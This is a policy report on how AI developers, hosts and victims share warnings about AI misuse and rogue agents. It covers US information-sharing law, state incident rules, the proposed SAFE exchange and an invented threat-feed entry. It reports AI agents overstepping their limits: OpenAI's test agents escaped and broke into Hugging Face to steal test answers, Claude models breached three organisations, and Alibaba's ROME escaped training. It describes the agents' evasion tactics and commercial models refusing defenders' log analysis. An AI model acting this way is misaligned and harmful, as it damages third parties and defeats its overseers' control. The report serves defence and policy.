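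A further proposal, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), is for an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts would combine information from many sources. A report described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) recommended making AI an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give AI companies access to federal services. An industry alliance has proposed an exchange for information about incidents involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

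The table shows what each existing or planned American channel could do for a hosting provider that builds no models.

| Channel | What it carries | State of play | Use to an ordinary host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Working since 2025, six members | None directly |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Technical indicators, mostly from government | Working for years | Can subscribe |
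| AI-ISAC | Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents concerning AI | No launch date in early 2026 | Depends on who may join |
| July 2026 coordination group | Software flaws that AI finds | Set up | Possibly advice on what to patch |
| Task force's reporting system | Developers' warnings to government | Planned | Depends on what the government passes on |

### The 2015 Act and its short extensions

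The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law on sharing threat information. It is often called CISA 2015, which can be confused with the agency CISA. The Act lets companies share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. It protects them from lawsuits over that sharing, and it exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the information they give the government from public-records requests.

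Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has since extended it for short periods. The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January (McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). It lapsed again on 30 January 2026 and was revived on 3 February until 30 September (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). The February law applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), so companies that had kept sharing during the gaps regained their protection, though they could not have known this when they decided whether to share. In September a temporary funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends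 key cyber info-sharing law*).

In early December the Act was again days from expiry. The House of Representatives had included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has made his support conditional on provisions to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked congressional negotiators to keep the ten-year renewal, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Experts consulted by Congress's audit office also wanted a long renewal (*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Starks notes that a possible change in the committee's leadership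 could alter the Act's prospects in 2027, after the current deadline.

The effect of a lapse is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might share less and that the market for some security services could collapse. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not noticed "too much change" among those already sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members already had contracts and were used to sharing before October 2025. AI developers and the hosts they might want to warn are more often newcomers, so the law's status may affect them more.

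### Whether the Act covers AI misuse

The Act does not mention AI, but it covers many of the traces that developers find because they look like any other evidence of an intrusion. In the invented case, it clearly covers the file hash, the fake delivery domain and the address of the server collecting passwords, so a developer could send them to the security firm or the host with the Act's protection.

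It is harder to say whether the Act covers illicit copying. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its information. It excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. A copier who opens accounts, pays for them and asks many questions may have done little more than break the developer's terms. The case for coverage is stronger if the copier used stolen keys or evaded technical limits. Developers can also argue that the exclusion applies only to consumers and that a rival company is not a consumer.

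Daniel told Roll Call that he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he said Congress should add distillation attacks. He favours a medium-length renewal, which would give legislators time to make that change. FDD also recommends amending the Act to cover AI companies explicitly.

If the Act's exemption does not apply, the companies have to rely on general antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, except for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Lists of suspected copiers come close to that exception because they contain data about large customers and how heavily they use each service. FDD says the gap has made developers cautious and suggests that the two agencies issue new advice. Sharing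 a jailbreak does not raise this problem because it contains no information about sales.

### What a developer may disclose about a customer

Privacy law affects how developers can share conversations, the part of the evidence that only they have. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the content of those communications, with exceptions. A company may disclose content if the customer consents, usually by accepting the terms of service, or to protect its own rights or property. It may also disclose content to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Records about a customer, such as a name or email address, have less protection. A company may generally give them to another company, but needs a legal order or an exception to give them to the government. The law predates chatbots by decades,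 and how far it applies to them is unsettled.

The 2015 Act eases this problem while it is in force, because it permits companies to share cyber threat indicators despite other laws. When it lapses, the older restrictions apply again. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information, but only if they know it is not directly related to the threat. The Congressional Research Service's summary omits this limit. The email address from which a criminal sends phishing messages can therefore stay in, but the names of the people he planned to deceive should usually come out, unless the recipient needs them to warn those people.

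In the invented case, the developer's lawyers would therefore quickly approve sharing the hash and the domain but hesitate over the transcript. A sensible compromise would be a short description, for example that the customer asked for text messages in Dutch about a parcel and for changes to a program that steals passwords. This would give the host a reason to look at the server while revealing little private information. A developer with European customers must also comply with European data protection law, which an American statute cannot override.

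### Incident reports to California and New York

Sharing under the Forum's agreement or the 2015 Act is voluntary, but California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

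California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a developer's loss of control of a model and the theft of a model's files, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An ordinary scam is not reportable, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies data may not be either, if nobody is hurt and the deception clause does not apply.

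The Frontier Model Forum worries that such duties will discourage voluntary sharing, because a company will describe fewer near misses to other members if doing so could oblige it to file a report. The Forum therefore wants legislators to define reportable incidents precisely and leave less serious events to voluntary channels. It represents companies that would prefer fewer obligations, but the concern is reasonable because near misses are often the most useful thing to share. Legislators could address it without narrowing the duty to report if they barred regulators from using material shared in good faith as evidence against the company that shared it.

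Neither state requires the developer to notify the company whose server an attacker or agent is using. California also exempts the reports from its public-records law, so a host could not use that law to obtain one. If a developer took the full 15 days to report, the attacker or agent might have abandoned the server two weeks before the host learned of it, even if the state forwarded the report at once.

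## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. No customer was misusing a model, so OpenAI had no account to ban and none of the payment details or customer conversations that usually start an investigation. Hugging Face could see an intruder but could not tell who was behind it. Each company had records that would have helped the other understand its own, but they did not connect their cases until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

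### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published the most detailed chronology in a technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face described the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | The agents are preparing but are not yet inside its systems | Does not know that its agents are on the internet |
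| 11 to 13 | Detects the intrusion and ends it | Still does not know |
| 16 | Announces that an autonomous agent system broke in, without knowing whose | Learns of the breach that day or the next |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 | Does not yet know the source | Receives an alert about agents in its own systems, links them to the hacking test and starts shutting the test down |
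| 20 | Recognises credentials that OpenAI reports, and finds traces of OpenAI in its own records | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | Is working with OpenAI on the investigation | Announces publicly that its models did it |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI first made contact. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. Willison, a programmer and blogger, worked from a video of OpenAI's talk at a security conference in early August. The technical report is later and more detailed, so 17 July is more likely.

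The attack's start date depends on whether the agents' preparations outside Hugging Face are counted. Hugging Face's reconstruction includes them and begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, The Wall Street Journal dated the attack to 11 July, when the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers, and counted roughly ten days until OpenAI confirmed its role.

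In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later technical report makes that claim look overstated. The alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did discover that its agents were misbehaving, but it needed Hugging Face's help to learn what they had done there. Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the discovery, because the company asked two research organisations to review the incident only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

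OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. The next day it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. The report was prompt and routine, but it concerned a product flaw and gave JFrog's other customers no reason to look out for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

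An even earlier incident took place at Hugging Face itself on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated OpenAI experiment used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The agents created a repository and set up a small program there to relay web requests. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July intrusion. A warning would still have let Hugging Face cancel the tokens, and its staff would have known that OpenAI's agents sometimes accessed systems without permission.

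### The missed match on 17 July

OpenAI and Hugging Face could have connected their investigations on Friday 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's investigation found, among other things, the network name of OpenAI's package server and an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed them. If they were already on Hugging Face's list of indicators that Friday, reading the list to OpenAI might have been enough to connect the two investigations, since OpenAI's engineers ought to have recognised the name of their own server.

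OpenAI had asked, as a customer, whether the breach had touched its data, and Hugging Face could answer that without listing the attacker's servers. Hugging Face presumably heard from many worried customers that week and had no particular reason to treat OpenAI as a possible source of the attack. It did not publish its indicators either. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, the replay of the attack on its website, removes hostnames and indicators or makes them generic. There was a good reason for this, because the storage account belonged to someone whose password had leaked, and publishing the account's name would have made its owner look responsible. Hugging Face could have avoided that by sending the list privately to the main AI developers and asking them to search their network records. The agents had been using the storage account since 9 July, so a search at OpenAI would have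 had a fair chance of finding it.

The two companies matched their findings three days later, almost by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in the storage account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the breach, and that its staff had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

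A stolen credential is an unusually good shared indicator. It is a long random string, so two investigators who find the same one can rule out coincidence. They can also compare hashes of it without revealing the credential. But its value as evidence depends on where the thief got it. Two unrelated attackers could both have found a token in a public file, whereas a credential taken from inside Hugging Face's servers is much stronger evidence of a single intrusion. The agents had both kinds, and OpenAI does not say which kind the two credentials were. The server name and the storage account removed most of the doubt.

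An exchange on 17 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which needed a warning by 11 July. Only OpenAI could have sent one that early, and it did not know that its agents were on the internet. The exchange might well have protected OpenAI, however. On 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for one of its security tools, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. If OpenAI had known on 17 July what its agents had done, it would presumably have stopped the tests before that happened.

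No formal channel connected the two companies. Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry alliance's proposed exchange for agent incidents came later, and under state laws developers' reports go to officials rather than victims. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but at the end of July it was still unclear whether and when the FBI had learned of the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI says the match came out of a direct conversation between the companies.

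### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions by combining its platform's logs with logs the agents had left on a machine they used as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts the actions by day and places 7,677 of them, or 44%, on 11 July. Most actions achieved nothing. The agents tried many routes, returned to old leads and switched channels when blocked, so the few steps that mattered were hard to find.

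Hugging Face also needed AI to find indicators in that volume of material. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. A victim without such a model ready would have found the indicators later and been slower to warn others.

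### Short-lived sandboxes

The agents ran much of their code in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that a cloud service can create and delete in moments. Each new sandbox started empty, so the agents reinstalled their tools, reconnected to the channels through which they received instructions, and continued.

Blocking a sandbox's internet address does little once the agents have moved to another one. A better option for the host is to limit how many sandboxes one customer can start in an hour, but researchers and software companies legitimately start thousands to test code. Another is to cut new sandboxes off from the internet unless the customer lists the sites they need. That would have hampered these agents considerably, but it would also break any program that downloads a software package or calls an outside service until someone makes the list. Many developers would find making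 it so tedious that they would allow every site.

A host could instead search for what stays the same across sandboxes. Agents that lose their tools with each new sandbox have to fetch them again, using some credential. If fifty short-lived sandboxes all log in to the same storage account, the account is worth reporting even though none of the sandboxes still exists. A university class working through an exercise would produce the same pattern, so this is a reason to investigate rather than to suspend anyone.

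### The hijacked sandbox at Modal

From 9 July the agents had a steadier base on a third company's platform. Hugging Face did not name the company at first, but Reuters identified it as Modal, a cloud computing provider, and Fortune confirmed this. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal explained that the agents had got into one customer's application. The customer had built it to run code from anyone on the internet and did not require a login. The agents did not breach Modal's own platform or the barriers between its customers, and Hugging Face later corrected its wording to make this clear.

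The agents used the application to relay traffic, pass on stolen data and stage the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 July they connected it to Hugging Face's private company network. The application was probably the best target for a takedown in the incident, because it stayed in one place for days, a single company could switch it off, and Hugging Face's investigators could trace the attack to it.

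If Modal had suspended the application, it would have cut off a customer whose only fault was leaving it unsecured. Giving the customer the usual notice and time for a fix could easily have taken longer than the attack. Blocking only the application's outgoing connections would have stopped the agents from using it as a relay, while still letting the customer serve visitors whose code did not need the internet. Modal already offers this control, along with logins and lists of permitted addresses, but leaves customers to configure them.

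If Modal had deleted the environment on receiving a complaint, it could also have destroyed evidence. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this application while it was fighting the intrusion, and its reconstruction depends on them. A host that suspects an agent should therefore freeze and copy a machine before wiping it, though the copy may contain other people's data and the host needs a legal basis for keeping it. Modal did not say in its statement when it learned of the intrusion or from whom.

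### Control traffic through ordinary websites

The agents used public web services instead of their own control server. OpenAI's update of 28 July lists sites for sharing snippets of text, services that record incoming web requests, and services that take screenshots of web pages, all of which programmers use every day. When an agent asks one of these services to fetch a page, the request comes from the service's address, not the agent's.

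One of the channels was on Hugging Face's own platform. A script on the servers that the agents had taken over checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. To a firewall, this looked like Hugging Face's servers connecting to Hugging Face. The company could remove the dataset with little effect on anyone else. Suspending the account behind it would lock out a legitimate user if the agents had got in with that user's leaked token. An automatic rule against fetching a file every five seconds would also catch harmless programs that check for updates, unless it applied only when the same machine wrote results back.

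Some traces of the intrusion stayed online long after both companies had investigated it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes almost a million web addresses in which agents had hidden fragments of code. The agents created most of them with a link shortener, a service that turns a long web address into a short one. Three of the investigators work at Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI agents had tried to use in June. The investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code, some containing keys that Hugging Face had cancelled in July. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links. It said the contents duplicated material it already had.

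The company that ran the shortener could have noticed the enormous number of new links created within a few days and set a limit. Most people create only a handful, so a limit would not have affected them, though businesses that send personalised links in bulk would have needed an exemption. If an outside defender blocked the shortener's whole domain, every legitimate link on it would break. But a company can block shorteners, text-sharing sites and screenshot services only on its production servers, where programs seldom need them, without affecting its employees' browsers. This has few drawbacks and doesn't require anyone to share an indicator.

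The agents also used the account at Organization 1 to store stolen credentials and attack code. They had found its password in a public archive of leaked text. Locking the account would have shut out its owner and might have broken other people's software that downloaded files from it. Cancelling the leaked password and removing only the agents' files would have done less damage. In all, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had entered. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services.

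The agents changed channels when one closed, so no single block would have stopped them. Shutting down the Modal application, the storage account and the dataset together would have hindered them much more, but someone would have had to notify three companies at about the same time.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

OpenAI was identified through a server name, a storage account and some stolen credentials, not through the way the model wrote or reasoned. On 16 July Hugging Face could tell from the speed and number of the actions that an AI system was at work, and it suspected software built for security research. It did not know which model was involved, or whether the attacker was using a developer's service or running an open-weight model privately.

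Hugging Face also could not reliably count the agents. Its reconstruction refers to a single autonomous agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to records at OpenAI's offices, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A host that believes there is one intruder may relax after closing one session.

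The agents' goal was a better clue to who was running them than their technique. The only customer content they took was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. An intruder that steals a test's answers is probably taking the test, so this would have narrowed the search to organisations that test AI models. It would not have singled out OpenAI, because Anthropic uses CyberGym too. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* has since used the same reasoning to attribute most of a set of messages to OpenAI's agents, based on the tasks the agents were trying to complete. This is reasonable as a lead, but a criminal who knew about it could plant test material to mislead investigators.

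In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing other reported activity by OpenAI agents, including visits to Australian government sites, using only public data. One service the agents had used publishes a searchable report on every page it opens, so anyone could read a record of their work there. But the investigators also found methods that left records erased or inaccessible, and they could not rule out access to sensitive data.

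Mistakes in attribution could be serious. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, predicted an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown AI system and could not rule out that such a model was responsible. Privately asking each large developer about the attack would have been an easy precaution.

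The announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. The company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two victims it could reach had not noticed, so they had nothing to share and the warning could only come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also passed indicators to PyPI, a public registry of Python software where one model had uploaded malware.

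The Hugging Face case was in several ways easy to solve. Hugging Face had skilled staff and its own AI tools, and it went public three days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI was a customer with a reason to get in touch, and its agents had left behind the name of one of its servers. A small web host might never have detected the agents or known whom to ask. Three days passed between first contact and the match, but a single case is little basis for predicting how long the next match would take. The case also can't show whether OpenAI would have come forward if Hugging Face had kept quiet, because the breach was already public by the time OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

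## The proposed exchange for incidents involving AI agents

Two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, technology companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a common system for reporting such events. They published a draft of the system, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for comment on 4 August 2026. The chip maker NVIDIA had launched the alliance a week earlier to develop open security tools, and by then it had more than 120 members. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs open-source software projects, took over the alliance from NVIDIA on 2 September.

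SAFE would collect confidential reports from its members, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. The proposed membership includes "evaluation, hosting, cloud and tool providers" as well as developers, companies that use AI, security researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). A hosting provider that builds no models could therefore join SAFE, though it cannot join the Frontier Model Forum. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

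### What members would report, and when

Members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator began to suspect it lacked permission. They would also report certain near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator who believed the target was a simulation would still have to report. Without this rule, members could have left out the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during tests without anyone ordering them.

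The table combines the deadlines reported by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | Who receives the information | What the member provides |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Affected organisations | Notice of the incident |
| 72 hours | Customers | Notice of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | SAFE | A confidential first report |
| 30 days | The public | A preliminary factual account, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
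| 90 days | Not specified | An update on repairs |

If these rules had applied in July, and the reporting period had begun when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, SAFE would have received the confidential report by 24 July, eleven days after the intrusion ended.

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, configurations, credentials, human approvals and a full timeline. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so every command passes through it. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that it is the agent's "flight recorder". A large company can keep such records for its own machines. Uber's monitoring system reconstructs the chain of events from prompt to outcome and handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines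 for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

Many other companies probably keep much less. In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm, suggests that companies ask how much of this evidence they could produce if an agent had gone rogue in their systems yesterday. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, warns that an event without these records may never be recognised as an incident. In that case SAFE would get the most information from the companies with the best records, which may not be the ones with the most incidents.

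### The aviation system behind the proposal

The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using it in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once flew through a corner of controlled airspace because another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He thought he was cleared to enter, but the controller had told him to remain clear. The mistake caused no harm, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day, so it was worth reporting.

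He could report it safely because reports go to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, and not to the aviation regulator. NASA also removes the pilot's name before anyone else sees the report and returns the identifying part of the form as proof of filing. The regulator waives the fine for an accidental violation if the pilot filed within ten days. Pilots get no such protection for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA publishes lessons from the reports in a bulletin that any pilot can read. Mitiga puts the total number of reports at roughly two million.

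In the United States, crash investigators use flight recorders, while NASA's system relies mainly on what pilots, controllers and other aviation staff choose to write. SAFE would ask companies both to report their mistakes voluntarily and to preserve detailed records that could prove fault. Those records would make SAFE's findings more reliable than a pilot's recollection, but they would also give companies a stronger reason not to report.

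### The draft's progress since August

SAFE was still a draft open for comment in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Nobody appears to have announced a revised or adopted version by early December. Amazon joined the alliance on the day the draft appeared, and Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are also members. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry a large share of the world's web traffic, contribute tools or research. The alliance therefore includes several companies that could act on a warning about an agent.

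OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, had still not joined the alliance in September. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the decision not to join to his concern that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. He called for mandatory safety testing of all models instead. His objection was to the alliance's promotion of open models, so it gives little indication of whether Anthropic would accept SAFE's reporting rules.

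Both companies also back Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for fixing flaws in open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. In September OpenAI also introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what OpenAI intended, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). If each large developer keeps its own framework, it will be harder for SAFE to compare their incidents.

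SAFE could still learn about an OpenAI agent from a member that the agent attacked. Hugging Face itself could have reported the July intrusion, but it would have had none of the prompts and could not have explained why the agents left their test.

### Objections to the draft

A company that reports to SAFE gets no legal protection in return. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that a victim's lawyer could demand the preserved evidence in court. The US information-sharing act of 2015, while in force, can protect a company from lawsuits over sharing an indicator, but it would not protect the company from lawsuits over the break-in that the indicator came from.

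NVIDIA says companies want to take part anyway. Julien Soriano, one of its security executives, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence to carry over. But that intelligence mostly concerns attacks by outsiders. A company that shares the address of a criminal's server admits nothing, whereas a SAFE member would be describing what its own agent did to someone else. Companies' enthusiasm in August is weak evidence of what they will do when a report could get them sued.

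Parnes argues that SAFE can work only if it remains a system for learning rather than disclosure. A company under a disclosure rule tends to share the minimum, and he wants engineers rather than lawyers to shape the discussion. But the 30-day public account will probably involve lawyers. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved could not decide on alone. Public lessons would also help small hosts, since few of them are likely to join.

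Justin Flores, who commented on Accascina's article, raised another problem with offering immunity. He doubted that legislators would grant it to AI companies after a summer of escaped agents. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if the pilot does not report it, but nobody outside an AI company can observe its agents that way. Accascina conceded the point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now. A partial solution is to protect reports of near misses but keep liability for actual damage, much as the aviation system excludes accidents.

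A third, technical difficulty is that agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy", according to Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, whom Muncaster quotes, because an agent may behave differently each time. Krell sees this as a reason for SAFE, since a description of how an agent probed a boundary and failed would help other companies that run similar systems. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions has no file hash, but an agent acting on that tendency still needs machines, accounts and network connections, which leave the usual traces. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept returning to the same storage account for days. A host can search for such traces even if nobody can explain the agent's behaviour.

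Brandon James Allen, also of Mitiga, thinks the scope is too narrow because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems. An agent that deletes its operator's customer records might not be reportable because it would harm nobody else's computers. This gap matters for learning from incidents but hardly affects hosting providers, which mainly need to hear about agents that reach systems outside the operator's own.

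### Learning from an incident and warning of one

SAFE's main purpose is to explain incidents so that companies can prevent similar ones. A live warning, which has to reach someone who can stop an agent while it is still active, needs different information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems by seven features, including their purpose, who sends and receives reports, and what happens afterwards. SAFE and a live warning system differ on all of these.

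In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the web pages an agent reads; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. For example, an agent might read a web page with hidden instructions and send customer data to a stranger's server. The developer may have failed to filter what the agent reads, the page was malicious, and the agent may have mistaken the page's text for its user's wishes. They say an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to separate these causes. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, could be especially revealing.

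The company hosting the stranger's server needs only the server's address, the time and some proof that stolen data arrived there. Sharing the chain of thought would require permission because it may contain the customer data itself, and waiting for that permission would delay the warning for no benefit. The host may be able to act on incomplete information if it arrives within an hour, even if a full investigation could take a month.

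The number of incidents would also be harder for a warning service to handle than for a learning exchange. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many may have been minor. At 15 minutes each, checking 20,000 incidents would take one analyst 5,000 hours, or nearly three years. A learning exchange could study a sample, but a warning service would have to sort reports as they arrived and would need software to do most of the checking.

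SAFE's published lessons could still help hosts prevent incidents. For agents that enter real systems by mistake, the draft suggests blocking outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and stopping the agent automatically when its permission is uncertain. A cloud company could build the first two into the sandboxes it rents out. SAFE might also publish detection rules, which specify the patterns security software should look for. Like the behavioural patterns in developers' threat reports, these rules would not identify which machine is carrying out an attack in progress.

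The draft's duty to notify affected organisations as soon as possible is the closest it comes to a live warning. An operator can do this only once it knows what its agent has done, and OpenAI did not know for more than a week. It is also unclear whether a host counts as affected when an agent rents one of its servers to attack someone elsewhere.

Warnings therefore have to come from outsiders as well. Flores mentioned ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that escaped its training environment. The infrastructure provider's cloud firewall detected the agent's traffic first. The team running the training assumed it was an ordinary security breach, and only learned that its own agent was responsible when it compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's records.

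### An invented feed entry for an agent

Suppose a small software company asks an AI agent to check whether its customers' passwords have leaked. The agent finds a leaked key for a freight company's booking system and uses it to log in. It then rents a server with the software company's payment card and tries leaked passwords at other freight companies. The first freight company notices the logins at night, doesn't know who is behind them, and sends the following entry to a threat feed.

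| Field | Invented value | Who could supply it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 203.0.113.24, active from 02:10 UTC on 14 May | The victim, the host or a security firm | Minutes for a sandbox, days for a rented server |
| Credential used | A hash of the leaked booking-system key | The victim or whoever issued the key | Until the issuer cancels it, then only for linking cases |
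| Model and operator | Both unknown | The operator or the developer; the host may know the customer | Until the operator changes model or supplier |
| Behaviour | Tries leaked passwords on freight companies' login pages and fetches commands from a text-sharing site every 20 seconds | The victim for the logins; the host or an investigator for the commands | Perhaps weeks |
| Confidence | High that the access was unauthorised, moderate that an AI agent did it | The author of the entry | Until new evidence arrives |
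| Expiry | 24 hours for the address, 30 days for the behaviour | The author of the entry | Needs renewal if the activity continues |
| Contact | The freight company's night security desk | The victim | Until the staff or number changes |

The IP address is the most useful field to a hosting provider if it comes with a time. A developer may have the wrong address, because an agent can run in two places. Its harness might call the model from an office in Leeds while its tools run on a server in Frankfurt. The developer's ordinary records would show the Leeds address, and the victim would see the Frankfurt address. The victim is therefore the better source for the address unless the developer also provides the agent's tools.

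The credential would help the freight company, which can cancel it, but not the host, which would have to recognise it inside encrypted traffic. If the agent had instead rented its server with a stolen hosting key, the host could find and revoke that key at once. Sharing a hash is safe only for long random keys, because anyone could recover a short password by hashing millions of guesses and comparing the results.

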